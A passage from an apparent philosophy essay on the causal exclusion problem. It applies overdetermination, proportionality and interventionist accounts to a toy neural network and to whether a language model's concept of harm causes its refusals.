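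Kroedel, in *The Exclusion Problem*, gives the usual reasons for denying that mental and brain causes produce an action twice over, as soldiers in a firing squad do a death. Deaths by firing squad are rare, but people act on their wishes all the time. The soldiers also cause the death independently of each other, and it would be a strange coincidence if every movement with a cause in the brain also had an independent mental cause acting at the same time.

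A chatbot's refusal can be caused twice over. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests and also installs a separate filter that checks each request and can block the reply without the model's help. When both react to a request for a poison recipe, the refusal has two sufficient causes. This is unremarkable because somebody installed the filter, but it would be strange if every refusal by every chatbot had a second mechanism that nobody had built and that always acted in step with the first.

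Kroedel replies that the comparison fails because a case of overdetermination need not resemble a typical one. Penguins are birds even though they can't fly as typical birds do. Similarly, mental causes might overdetermine their effects without the overdetermination being rare or coincidental. In the toy network, the pattern a = 2, b = 1 guarantees C, so it is no coincidence that the pattern and C occur together.

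Kim's principle, however, exempts only independent causes such as the two assassins, and C depends on the pattern. Anyone who defends C as a cause therefore has to explain why a second cause that depends on the first is harmless. Bennett agrees that this needs explaining, and thinks it unsatisfactory to insist that a mental event and its physical basis are distinct and then just announce that they do not compete.

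### Bennett's test

Bennett first explained why they do not compete in *Why the exclusion problem seems intractable* (2003). Her explanation uses a test for overdetermination. Two events X and Y overdetermine an effect only if both of these statements are true:

- If X had occurred without Y, the effect would still have occurred.
- If Y had occurred without X, the effect would still have occurred.

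They must also be true *nonvacuously*, which means the situation after "if" has to be possible. Logicians usually count a statement such as "if there were a square circle, the effect would have occurred" as true, but only because no counterexample is possible.

Two parallel units meet the condition. Let p = q = 1 and let the output be min(1, p + q), the smaller of 1 and the sum, which here is min(1, 2) = 1. If we remove either unit by setting it to 0, the output is still min(1, 1) = 1. If we remove both, it falls to 0. The table compares this pair with pairs from the toy network, starting each time from a = 2, b = 1, d = 1.

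| X and Y | Output if X occurs without Y | Output if Y occurs without X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 and q = 1, with output min(1, p + q) | 1 | 1 | Meets the condition |
| C is present, and *d* is on | 0 | 0 | Joint causes |
| C is present, and a unit that feeds nothing has the value 1 | 1 | 0 | Only C can be a cause |
| C is present, and a + b ≥ 2 | Impossible | Impossible | One property described twice |
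| C is present, and a = 2, b = 1 | 1 | Impossible | Does not meet the condition |

The last row is the case in dispute. C can occur without the pattern a = 2, b = 1. For instance, C occurs when both units equal 1, and the output is still 1. But the pattern cannot occur without C. By Bennett's test, C and the pattern that realizes it do not overdetermine the output, even if each is sufficient for the output when *d* is on.

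The toy network contains real overdetermination between units. In the state a = 2, b = 2, d = 1, setting either *a* or *b* to 0 leaves C present and the output at 1, while setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. Unlike C and its realizer, these two units can vary separately.

One can object that impossibility makes the test too easy to pass. Kroedel does not rely on it, partly because dualists can't. He argues instead that X without Y might fail to produce the effect. If someone had a headache without the usual firing of nerve fibers, some other mechanism would have to replace the firing, and the replacement might disturb the connection to the hand that reaches for an aspirin. This argument fails in the original toy network, where every realizer of C gives y = 1 when *d* is on. It succeeds if we delete the second ReLU term, because replacing (1, 1) with (2, 1) then keeps C present but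 changes the output. So Kroedel's argument works only where C predicts the output poorly, and we need Bennett's where C predicts it well.

Bennett's argument also has to cover cases where the physical event does not guarantee the mental one by itself. Nerve fibers could fire in a petri dish without any pain, but then no hand would jerk back from a stove either. So it is false that the hand would still have moved if the fibers had fired without the pain. She holds that the surroundings that make the firing a pain also let it move the hand.

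When a concept is defined by its role, the conditions that make the activations count as the concept can differ from those that make them cause the output. Kim's functional reduction would define the concept of harm by its typical causes and effects. If we copy the relevant activations into a model whose later weights use them differently, there is no concept of harm and no refusal, as Bennett would expect. But suppose further training changes only the early weights, so that requests for cake recipes now produce those activations and harmful requests no longer do. By this definition, the activations are no longer the concept of harm, but the unchanged later weights still turn them into a refusal. Because the activations produce the effect without the concept, the pair can meet the condition for overdetermination. Bennett's test therefore rules out overdetermination only if the activations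 and the later weights settle whether the concept is present. C passes the test, but a concept that depends on what usually triggers the activations may not.

*Overdetermination, Causal Exclusion, and the Insufficiency of Mental Causation* (2024) objects that Bennett assumes the mental cause is sufficient for its effect, and that physicalists cannot establish this. It proposes that the mental cause is necessary instead. In the original toy network, C is sufficient for y = 1 when *d* is on. Without the second ReLU term, C is necessary for y = 2 but not sufficient. Whether a real concept is sufficient therefore depends on how well it fits the network.

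Some philosophers suspect that the problem comes from picturing causation as a push or a transfer of energy, which an effect could receive twice. On a rival view, causes are what effects depend on. Bennett thinks changing views does not solve the problem. Both views allow for firing squads, in which two shots are each enough to cause the death, so any theory of causation has to distinguish these cases from ordinary mental causation. Bennett argues that only the relation between the two causes can do that.

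Another limit of her solution is that it blocks an argument that C causes nothing without proving that C causes something. Proving that requires a positive argument, for example that C makes the difference to the output or that changing C changes the output.

### Redundant parts of real networks

Networks do contain redundant causes, and these are hard for researchers to find. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes the standard method, which is to replace one component's activation with a different value and see how much the output changes. The new value may come from another input or be an average over many inputs. If the output barely changes, the researcher leaves the component out of the explanation.

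With p = q = 1 and output min(1, p + q), this method finds neither unit. Mueller gives a more realistic version, in which two neurons each raise a third neuron close to its ceiling. Removing either one makes little difference because the other keeps the third near its ceiling, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Mueller thinks this is a serious risk because redundancy is common in trained networks. Engineers can remove many of a network's weights without much loss of performance.

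A different kind of redundancy occurs in language models. Mueller cites backup attention heads and the Hydra effect. An attention head is a component that carries information from one token's position to another's. In these cases, one component produces an effect and, while it is active, cancels the contribution of another that could have produced it. When researchers remove the active component, the backup takes over. Philosophers call this preemption, as when a rock breaks a bottle a moment before a second rock would have.

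Mueller says that researchers would find the active component by removing it, and would find the backup only afterwards. This is right if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. With a perfect backup, researchers would miss the active component too, because removing either one alone would not change the output.

Preemption also shows a limit of Bennett's test. Kroedel points out that both of Bennett's statements are true of the two rocks, although only one rock broke the bottle. This does not refute the test, which she offers as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. But it means that a researcher who finds that neither component is needed cannot yet say whether both caused the output or one was only a backup.

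Bennett credits a harder case for the test to Martin Jones. A reluctant soldier aims at the victim only if his colleague has already fired, and otherwise shoots into the air. Both bullets arrive together, so the death looks overdetermined, but if the reluctant soldier had fired alone, the victim would have lived. One of Bennett's replies is that the relevant event is his firing *at the victim*, which would have killed the victim with or without the other shot. Networks present a similar choice between two experiments. If *q* switches on only when *p* does, then turning *p* off and letting the network run gives an output of 0. Turning *p* off while holding *q* at 1 gives an output of 1, and only this second experiment shows what *q* = 1 can do by itself.

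Mueller did not know of any confirmed firing-squad case in a large language model, where several components are active together and any one of them would have been enough to produce the output. Components' effects usually add up. If the output were p + q instead of min(1, p + q), removing one unit would lower it from 2 to 1, so removing each unit in turn would reveal both. Mueller suggests building toy models with known redundancy and using them to develop methods for finding it. He also recommends switching components on where they are normally off. Starting from p = q = 0, turning on *p* alone raises min(1, p + q) from 0 to 1, which shows an effect that removing *p* while *q* is active would miss.

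Testing combinations of components would be more thorough, but the number of tests grows quickly. Among 100 components there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

Each of these pairs consists of two separate components at the same level, not a concept and its realizer. Either component can be active without the other, so their redundancy doesn't support the idea that levels compete. Redundancy does affect how to interpret a failed experiment. If a researcher removes the pattern that carries the concept of harm at one place and the model still refuses, the concept may have had no effect there, or a second pathway may have produced the refusal.

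### Shared causal powers

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson explain in a different way why the effect is not caused twice. A property's causal powers are what having that property contributes to bringing about effects in given circumstances. On their subset view, the realizer has all the causal powers of the property it realizes, plus others.

In the toy network, the pattern a = 2, b = 1 can make the second ReLU term equal 1, make t = 1 and, when *d* is on, make y = 1. C lacks the first of these powers, because the second ReLU term is 0 when both units equal 1. It has the other two, because all six of its realizers have them. On the subset view, C has only the powers that its realizers share, so it stays a single kind instead of splitting into three, as it might under Kim's principles.

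Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, explains the strategy's appeal with a race. If Inez García-Johnson wins, the García and Johnson families both have a winner, but there is only one win. Likewise, if C and its realizer share the power that produces the output, that power is exercised only once.

An obvious objection is that the realizer then causes all the effects by itself. It has every power that C has, and more, so we could account for every effect without listing C as a cause. Defenders accept the premise. Wilson grants that the realized property has no novel powers, and Bennett thinks that no physicalist should want any. A mind with powers of its own would either violate the completeness of physics or genuinely overdetermine its effects. In *Exclusion Again*, she says that physicalism itself, not the exclusion argument, rules out independent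 mental causes.

Defenders reply that a property can share a power and still have it. If a winner belongs to both the Johnson and García families, each family has a winner. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that C has powers to share. Bennett points out that Wilson builds this assumption into her definition, on which the higher-level property has *some* of the powers of its base. Someone who doubts that C causes anything can therefore deny that C fits the definition.

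Bennett also thinks the view assumes more than it seems to. To rule out overdetermination, the higher-level and lower-level properties must share literally the same power, which requires powers to be things that we can count and tell apart. It is not enough for the higher-level property to have fewer powers. A rock has fewer powers than a phone, since it cannot make calls, but if two people throw a rock and a phone at a window together, the two can overdetermine its breaking. Exactly similar powers are not enough either, because two identical rocks can also overdetermine the breaking. Wilson says that talk of powers is just shorthand for causal contributions and commits her to nothing controversial. Bennett doubts that Wilson can stay neutral in this way and still say that there is strictly only one cause, but does not claim to have shown that it is impossible.

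In a network, we can count the separate contributions to the output. The sum p + q has one term for each unit, and either term could have been there without the other. The formulas of the toy network have terms for *a* and *b* but no additional term for C. Whatever C contributes to the output, it contributes through a + b, as the pattern does. This gives "the same power" a meaning that a researcher can check without a theory of what powers are. It does not settle whether C causes the output, since Kim could say that the missing term shows that C does nothing.

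### What laypeople think

Kim called the ban on two sufficient causes "virtually an analytic truth" (roughly, true by the meanings of the words) and said that his exclusion problem arises from an ordinary understanding of causation. In *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested whether people without philosophical training share this understanding. They asked about invented plants and rocks rather than the mind, because many people may not be physicalists about the mind.

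In the plant story, lizards that eat a plant called a yorgi get arteritis, a harmless condition in which the arteries have small tears. Some participants read that all yorgis are made of heavy alpha-molecules, which crack the artery linings by bumping against them. Others read that some yorgis are instead made of sharp beta-molecules, which cut the linings, so that being a yorgi has two realizers. A lizard then eats a yorgi made of alpha-molecules and gets arteritis.

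In the first experiment, 68 participants had to choose whether the plant caused arteritis because it was a yorgi or because it was made of alpha-molecules. The researchers concentrated on the 52 who agreed that a yorgi is nothing more than its molecules. These people clearly favored the molecules when there was one realizer, but neither answer was significantly more popular when there were two. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Kim's view were intuitive, because a second realizer should then have made people more likely to choose the molecules.

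People who must choose one answer cannot show whether they think one cause excludes the other, so the second experiment, with 322 participants, let them say that both answers were true. It also asked some people what "caused" the illness, some what "physically produced" it and some what "made the difference" to it. The third experiment, with 218 participants, gave arteritis two forms as well, and asked about both the arteritis and the tiny holes that constituted it in this lizard. The table gives the percentage who said that both the plant kind and the molecules were causes, among those who agreed that a yorgi is nothing more than its molecules (or gave the same answer about the rocks). In each cell, the first figure is for one realizer and the second is for two.

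| Question | "Made the difference" | "Caused" | "Physically produced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: the high-level effect | 88, 55 | 81, 70 | 74, 77 |
| Experiment 3: the arteritis | 86, 52 | 71, 64 | 88, 65 |
| Experiment 3: the tiny holes | 90, 35 | 81, 28 | 82, 24 |

For high-level effects, most people in every group accepted both causes. In the second experiment, only 9 to 23 percent of each group gave the answer that fits Kim's view, that the molecules were a cause and the plant kind was not. The wording about physical production, which is closest to how Kim thought of causation, did not make people significantly more likely to agree with him.

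The tiny holes are the exception. When yorgis and arteritis both had two forms, 64 to 71 percent of people said that only the molecules caused the holes. People were willing to rule out the plant kind as a cause of a detailed effect, but not of a general one.

People may have accepted both answers about arteritis because both seemed close enough to the truth. Blanchard and colleagues doubt this, because the same leniency should have led most people to accept both answers about the holes.

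These data are evidence against Kim's claim that his principle is intuitive, but only weak evidence against the principle itself, because a good theory of causation could still imply a principle that most people reject. The participants were American users of an online platform, and the stories described only two realizers and explained in detail how each worked. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that people may be less willing to call the low-level property a cause when there are many realizers or when the mechanism is hard to describe. Both conditions hold for a language model's concepts, so judgments about chatbots might be even further from Kim's, but the experiments did not test this.

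## Which level makes the difference to the output?

In the plant experiments, people's judgments about causes depended on how detailed the effect was. Some philosophers think this is correct because a cause should be about as specific as its effect, a requirement they call proportionality. On this view, a general effect such as a refusal should be attributed to a general cause such as the concept of harm. The exact activations may be too specific to be the cause, even though they are sufficient to produce the refusal.

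### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in 1992 with a pigeon named Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes a modest and a bold version of Yablo's conclusion. The modest version is that "the red color caused her to peck" is a better causal claim than "the scarlet color caused her to peck". The bold version is that the claim about red is true and the claim about scarlet is false. Scarlet is too specific because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red.

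Yablo's condition is that the cause must be *enough* for the effect, so that nothing more was needed, and the effect must *require* the cause, so that nothing less would have done. To test this, he asks whether one factor "screens off" another. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* says that X screens off Y if the effect would still have occurred had X occurred without Y. Redness screens off scarlet because Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target, so the pecking did not require scarlet. Merely having a color was not enough for the pecking, because she would have ignored a blue target.

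In the toy network, with *d* on and the actual pattern (2, 1), C corresponds to red, the exact pattern to scarlet, and the looser condition a + b ≥ 1 to having a color. The output did not require the exact pattern, because C also holds at (1, 1) and *y* is still 1 there. The looser condition is not enough for the output, because it holds at (1, 0), where *y* is 0. C is both required and enough.

Yablo assumed that a mental state is related to its realizer as red is to scarlet, so that the realizer could not occur without the state. This is true of C, which is just a condition on *a* and *b*, but it may not be true of a concept of harm defined by its typical causes and effects, since retraining the early weights could make cake recipes produce the activations that now realize that concept.

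### Two conditions for making a difference

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, wanted a version of proportionality that does not depend on Yablo's assumption. They take a cause to be a difference-maker. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if both of these conditions hold in every relevantly similar situation:

- Presence condition: if F is present, G is present.
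- Absence condition: if F is absent, G is absent.

Their example is a drug that cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. "A dose above 50 mg" did not make the difference, because patients who take 100 mg stay ill, which violates the presence condition. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" did not make the difference either, because patients who take 200 mg recover, which violates the absence condition. "A dose of at least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

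The toy network can move one step from (2, 1) by lowering *a* to 1, lowering *b* to 0 or raising *b* to 2, and *y* stays at 1 each time. Of all eight other patterns, five leave *y* at 1 and three make it 0. The table shows whether each of four candidate causes of y = 1 meets the two conditions, with *d* on and all nine patterns counted as relevantly similar.

| Candidate | *y* where it is present | *y* where it is absent | Condition violated |
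|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly (2, 1) | 1 | 1 in five patterns, 0 in three | Absence |
| a + b ≥ 1 | 1 in six patterns, 0 in two | 0 | Presence |
| a ≥ 1 | 1 in five patterns, 0 at (1, 0) | 0 in two patterns, 1 at (0, 2) | Both |
| C, that is, a + b ≥ 2 | 1 in all six patterns | 0 in all three patterns | None |

C is the difference-maker, not the exact pattern. The condition a ≥ 1 is as high-level as C, and six patterns satisfy it too, but it is not a difference-maker. So a grouping is a cause only if the details it ignores make no difference to the effect.

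List and Menzies apply the conditions to an experiment on monkeys. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes intentions to reach for things. From the neurons' average firing rates, their program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 percent accuracy. Many different sequences of firing give the same average. List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention caused the reach and that the particular firing pattern did not. The case resembles the toy network, since an average, like a + b, ignores how the total is made up. However, a program that is wrong a third of the time is not enough to establish the two strict conditions, and predicting a reach does not show what would happen if the intention changed.

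### A more detailed effect

Suppose the network also computes u = a + 3b. Every pattern gives a different value:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| **a = 1** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **a = 2** | 2 | 5 | 8 |

In the actual state, *u* is 5. The exact pattern now meets both conditions, because *u* is 5 only at (2, 1). C violates the presence condition, since it is also present at (1, 1), where *u* is 4. The network's state and the weights that compute *y* are the same as before, and only the effect we are asking about has changed.

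The question "What caused the output?" is therefore incomplete until we specify which feature of the output we want to explain. A refusal is a coarse effect, like *y*, so List and Menzies' conditions favor the concept of harm as its cause. The exact token probabilities are more like *u*, because almost any change in the activations would alter them slightly.

Weslake's *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion* illustrates the same split in a person. Someone intends to dial a phone number, and a certain neural pattern realizes the intention. The person dials, and their hand shakes. If a slightly different pattern had realized the same intention, the person would still have dialed, but their hand would not have shaken. The neural pattern therefore makes a difference to the shaking but not to the dialing.

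List and Menzies can exclude C as a cause of *u* = 5 only by departing from David Lewis's standard theory of "if" statements. On that theory, "if P, then Q" is true when Q holds in all the closest situations in which P holds. Lewis added that the actual situation is closer to itself than any other situation is. Since C is present and *u* is 5, "if C were present, *u* would be 5" is then automatically true. Because *u* is never 5 when C is absent, C would meet both conditions.

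List and Menzies therefore allow other situations to tie with the actual one. If (1, 1) ties with (2, 1), the statement is false and C does not make a difference to *u*. If nothing ties with (2, 1), both C and the exact pattern make a difference. Jäger objects in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) that the theory does not explain which situations tie, although its verdicts can depend on which ones do.

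### Can a concept exclude its own realizer?

The usual exclusion argument takes the low-level state to be the cause and rules out the high-level one. List and Menzies found that a high-level cause can also exclude its low-level realizer, which they call downwards exclusion. In the toy network, C makes a difference to *y* and (2, 1) does not, so on their account the concept is the cause and its realizer is not.

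List and Menzies also prove that a high-level difference-maker excludes its realizer exactly when its causal relation to the effect is *realization-insensitive*, meaning that the effect would still occur under some small changes in how the high-level state is realized. For example, moving from (2, 1) to (1, 1) keeps both C and y = 1, so C excludes (2, 1). List and Menzies think that psychology and other sciences above physics typically look for such relations. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List extends the argument to free will. He argues that people's mental states are the difference-makers for their actions because they vary with those actions more robustly than the exact brain states do. He has since asked the same question about AI systems.

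Weslake points out an odd consequence of this result. List and Menzies accept that the pattern (2, 1) is sufficient for y = 1 when *d* is on, but they have to deny that it is a cause of y = 1. In general, they have to say that some physical events have a sufficient physical condition but no physical cause. Weslake finds it much more plausible that whatever is causally sufficient for an effect is also a cause of it.

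He traces the trouble to the absence condition, which requires that *every* relevant alternative would change the effect. Standard interventionist theories require only that *some* alternative would. He develops a point from James Woodward and from Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober with the example of a plant that survives on a moderate amount of water but dies if it gets none or too much. Nobody waters it, and it dies. Not watering it obviously caused its death, but the absence condition fails because too much water would also have killed it. To satisfy the condition, we would have to call "no water or too much water" the cause, which is strange.

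If only one alternative has to change the output, (2, 1) is a cause of *y* = 1, because (0, 0) would have made *y* 0. C is also a cause, because its absence would have made *y* 0. With the alternatives stated explicitly, the pattern's being (2, 1) rather than (0, 0) caused the output to be 1, but its being (2, 1) rather than (1, 1) did not. Weslake counts the weaker requirement's natural fit with such contrasts in its favor.

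### Which alternatives are near enough?

Whether the absence condition holds depends on what would have happened instead. List and Menzies find it natural to assume that a target that was not scarlet would have been some other shade of red. Weslake replies that the story does not say how the target came to be scarlet. He thinks we judge the cause of the pecking the same way whether or not the alternative would have been another shade of red. If so, our judgments do not depend on which alternative is nearest.

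Jäger describes a case in which considering the nearest alternative gives the wrong answer. Scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box, draw one at random and show it to Sophie. It happens to be the crimson one. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. Crimson therefore meets both conditions, even though the exact shade matters no more than it did before.

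The same can happen in a network. Suppose the toy network receives only two inputs, one that produces (2, 1) and one that produces (0, 0). If the pattern had not been (2, 1), it would have been (0, 0), and *y* would have been 0. The exact pattern is now a difference-maker, although the weights have not changed. A researcher who compares a language model's activations on one harmful and one harmless prompt has a similar problem, because they cannot use that comparison to distinguish the concept of harm from the exact activations on the harmful prompt.

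The grouping a ≥ 1 also changes status. It failed when all nine patterns counted, but it passes if only the patterns one step from (2, 1) tie with it as closest. The grouping holds at (2, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 2), and *y* is 1 in all of them. The nearest pattern with a = 0 is (0, 1), where *y* is 0. Passing it is not a mistake, because if *b* stays at 1, the output is 1 exactly when *a* is at least 1. The verdict depends on whether *b* can vary or is treated as part of the background.

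Jäger's repair draws on Yablo's idea that the effect must require the cause. Besides asking what would have happened without (2, 1), he asks what would have happened if C had been present without (2, 1). The output would still have been y = 1, whichever inputs the network normally receives, so it did not require the exact pattern. This resolves the problem with the two-input case.

List and Menzies set aside cases with backups, which raise a different difficulty. If an attention head has a perfect backup, the active head violates the absence condition, while "one of the two heads is working" satisfies it. But the output came from one particular head, and an account on which that head was not a cause leaves out something a researcher would want to know. Holding the backup inactive while removing the active head correctly identifies the active head as a cause, but this compares the actual case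 with one that would not have come about by itself.

### Choosing the variables

Without some limit, proportionality favors absurdly general causes. Sophie would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. "A red target, or food, or a tickle, or electrical stimulation" therefore seems to fit the pecking better than "a red target", yet nobody would prefer it as an explanation. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* takes this version of the case from Franklin-Hall and notes that Shapiro and Sober raise the same problem. The problem also arises for a chatbot with a separate filter. "The model's concept of harm was present or the filter was triggered" fits every refusal, but someone who asks why the chatbot refused a particular request wants to know which of the two it was.

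The survey also lists McDonnell among those who object that more general causes are often no better. Socrates died because he drank hemlock. Another poison would have killed him as well, so "he drank some poison" is more proportional. If proportionality were a condition on truth, it would be false that the hemlock killed him, and many other everyday causal claims would be false for the same reason. This is a strong objection to the bold version of Yablo's claim. The modest version is easier to defend, but its defenders still have to explain why "hemlock" seems a perfectly good answer.

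Jäger blocks the strange lists by excluding causes that are "badly disjunctive", which roughly means that the list as a whole is much less natural than each item on it. He thinks mental states are not badly disjunctive, and that being in pain may well be more natural than any of the countless detailed brain states that could realize it. But how natural something looks depends heavily on how it is described, since C looks arbitrary as a list of six patterns and natural as a + b ≥ 2. A language model's concept of harm has a similarly short description if the model represents harm along one direction in its activations, but it may be closer to a list if the model handles English and French requests by separate routes.

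A variable is a set of alternatives, so choosing a variable already settles which differences count. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes an approach, due to Woodward, that judges a variable by the equation connecting it to the effect. The equation should be accurate, it should be exhaustive, meaning that it covers every relevant situation, and it should be parsimonious, meaning that different values of the cause do not give the same value of the effect. Four ways of describing *a* and *b* then compare as follows for *y*, with *d* on:

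| Values of the variable | Accurate | Exhaustive | Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine patterns | Yes | Yes | No |
| (2, 1) or (0, 0) | Yes | No | Yes |
| a ≥ 1 or a = 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C present or C absent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

C comes out best because it separates the patterns that give 1 from those that give 0, which is the only way of dividing the nine patterns that meets all three standards. This should make us suspicious, because we could make the same kind of division for any effect. "The output was 1 because the pattern was one of those that make it 1" would be a perfectly proportional explanation, but an uninformative one.

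"Because C was present" is informative because C's definition, a + b ≥ 2, does not mention the output. This condition picks out exactly the patterns with *y* = 1 because of the network's weights, and deleting the second ReLU term would make *y* vary among the patterns with C. Similarly, in a real model, a researcher who defines "the concept of harm" as whatever activations lead to a refusal has guaranteed that the concept will match refusals. To learn whether the concept of harm causes refusals, the researcher has to identify it in some other way, perhaps by which requests people judge harmful, and then check whether the activations it groups together lead to refusals.

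Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, note that levels of description are easy to create, because any choice of details to leave out produces one. Dropping decimal places from a measurement gives a new level but no new insight. They report Eleanor Knox's argument that in physics a useful level needs a useful change of variables. Rounding every activation in a language model to one decimal place would group many patterns together, but nobody would expect the groups to be concepts.

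### Two causes and one better explanation

Woodward, who developed the best-known form of interventionism, defends a milder reading of proportionality. He counts both the exact pattern and C as causes of y = 1, but thinks C gives the better explanation. On this reading, proportionality is a reason to prefer some true causal claims to others, and it can justify using a high-level variable but doesn't require it.

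Conditional irrelevance justifies using C. Once we know whether C is present, further detail about *a* and *b* makes no difference to *y*. If C is present and *d* is on, *y* is 1 for all six realizers, and if C is absent, *y* is 0 for all three remaining patterns. The detail does affect *u*, which takes six different values when C is present.

In a real model the detail will rarely be completely irrelevant, so it helps to measure how much of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) C accounts for. Suppose all nine patterns are equally likely and *d* is on. C then accounts for all the variance in *y*, or 62.5 percent without the second ReLU term. It accounts for about 53 percent of the variance in *u*, so C helps predict *u*, but an explanation that stopped at C would leave out almost half of the variance.

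Woodward also gives a practical reason to use high-level variables. By the standards of his later work, an explanation from fundamental physics would be best, but nobody has one, since we never know a pigeon's exact physical state. This reason is weaker for a network, because anyone with a copy can record its exact activations. The preference for C then has to rest on conditional irrelevance and on the fact that people cannot follow billions of multiplications.

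Weslake agrees that proportionality concerns explanation and not causation. He thinks "red" explains Sophie's pecking better than "scarlet" because it tells us more about how the pecking would change if the target did, applies to more situations, and would remain true under more changes to the actual situation. He adds that people expect a speaker to give the most informative explanation available, so someone who says "because it was scarlet" falsely suggests that another red would not have worked, though the statement itself can still be true.

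### Explanations as messages to a listener

If the choice between C and the exact pattern is about what to tell people, it should depend on what they already know. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) build a formal theory on this idea in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. In their example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says she was just in Rome. This is a good explanation if Bob can infer that Rome was sunny, but a poor one if he knows it rained there all week.

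The theory represents the listener's knowledge as a set of possible situations, each with a probability. A situation specifies how the causes work and what values they have. The message "because X" is true in the situations where X was an actual cause of the fact in question. A literal listener discards the situations where the message is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A speaker then picks a message by considering how the listener will interpret it. Harding and colleagues argue that familiar virtues of explanations emerge from this process and need not be built into the definition of an explanation.

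They do not discuss activations and concepts, but the literal listener is easy to apply to the toy network. Suppose a listener knows that *d* is on and that the output was 1, but not which of two networks produced it. One is the toy network, and the other outputs 1 only for the pattern (2, 1). Before the listener learned the output, both networks and all nine patterns were equally likely. An output of 1 leaves seven possibilities, six from the toy network and one from the other, so the listener gives the toy network a probability of 6/7, or about 86 percent.

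Suppose a factor counts as a cause if some alternative to it would have changed the output. "Because C was present" is then true in all seven possibilities, so the probability of the toy network stays at 86 percent. "Because *a* was 2 and *b* was 1" is true in only two, one for each network, so that probability drops to 50 percent. The correct output for (1, 1) is 1, which a listener told about C would predict with 86 percent confidence, compared with 50 percent for a listener told the exact pattern. The more detailed explanation is true, but it makes the listener worse at predicting the network, much as "because it was scarlet" would make someone worse at predicting what Sophie does.

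The ranking is reversed for a listener who already knows how the toy network works. This person can infer from the output that C was present, so hearing about C adds nothing, but the exact pattern would let them calculate that *u* was 5. An engineer debugging a model may be in this position, but most people who ask why a chatbot refused are not.

The account ranks explanations but does not determine which of them are causal. Harding and colleagues take the notion of an actual cause from existing theories, choosing ones that count both causes in cases of overdetermination. A defender of exclusion could keep the whole model of conversation but use a stricter notion of cause, on which "because C was present" is false in every situation.

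### Does proportionality answer the exclusion argument?

The competing accounts give different verdicts on why the output is 1 at the pattern (2, 1). The last column gives the status of the principle that a state and its realizer never both cause the same effect.

| Account | Exact pattern a cause? | C a cause? | The principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Yes | No | True |
| List and Menzies | No | Yes | True of some systems, false of others |
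| Jäger | No | Yes | Always true |
| Weslake and Woodward | Yes | Yes | False |

Jäger's theory shows that we can keep the principle and still count C as a cause if we give up the claim that every physical effect has a cause at the lowest level. So C's status as a cause depends on treating causes as difference-makers, not on whether the principle is true. On that view, C is a cause whether every alternative must change the output or only one must. Proportionality then matters only for whether the exact pattern is also a cause or just a worse explanation.

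But Kim's principle is about sufficient causes. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that an exclusionist can concede that the activations are not difference-makers and still claim that, because they are sufficient, they leave no causal role for the concept. Showing that (2, 1) is too specific does not answer this claim. A defender of the concept must argue that making a difference is enough to be a cause, even when something else is sufficient for the effect.

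Kim would deny that. He understood causation as production, in which a cause generates its effect, and he thought this relation was stronger than one event depending on another. List and Menzies answer that he never explained what production is. If production means that the cause guarantees the effect in a wide range of circumstances, then a man's taking contraceptive pills produces his not becoming pregnant, although he would not have become pregnant without them either.

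Production has a clearer meaning for a network than for a brain, because each unit's value comes from a formula that uses earlier units. In this sense the exact values of *a* and *b* produce *y*, and C does not appear in any formula. But a change in an input can take part in producing *y* without affecting the result. In the toy network, when *a* rises from 1 to 2 while *b* stays at 1, both ReLU terms rise by 1 and the increases cancel. The increase in *a* therefore doesn't help explain why the output was 1 and not 0, just as the man's pills don't help explain why he is not pregnant.

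Weslake also argues against the exclusion principle without starting from a theory of causation. We have good evidence that every caused event has a sufficient physical condition and that states distinct from those conditions cause some events, so the principle is false. Few people would reject the everyday examples, such as a wish that leads to an action, but whether a concept ever causes a network's output is the point in dispute. Examples for networks would have to come from experiments that change a concept and record what happens to the output, and it is not obvious what changing C alone would involve.

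## Can a concept be changed while the activations are held fixed?

In the toy network, C is a condition on *a* + *b*, so changing C requires changing *a* or *b*. This is a problem for interventionists, who test a cause by changing it in a way that affects the outcome only through that cause. The activations affect the output themselves, so a critic can conclude that no experiment tests C and that only the activations cause the output.

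### What counts as an intervention

In a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's volume, the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss gives an example that shows why interventionists need a strict definition of an intervention. Someone takes every pill with a large glass of water, which eases headaches caused by dehydration. A useless drug will then seem to work, because her headaches often improve after she takes it. The water is a confounder, a factor that affects the outcome and varies together with the supposed cause.

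Woodward's definition from 2003, which Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, quotes in full, excludes such cases. Call the outside action I, the supposed cause X and the outcome Y. I must meet four conditions:

1. I causes X. An experimenter's instruction has to make the person take the drug.
2. I overrides the other causes of X. Whether she takes the drug must depend only on the instruction, and not on how bad her headache is.
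3. I affects Y only through X. An experimenter who serves the drug in a glass of water violates this condition, because the water affects the headache without going through the drug.
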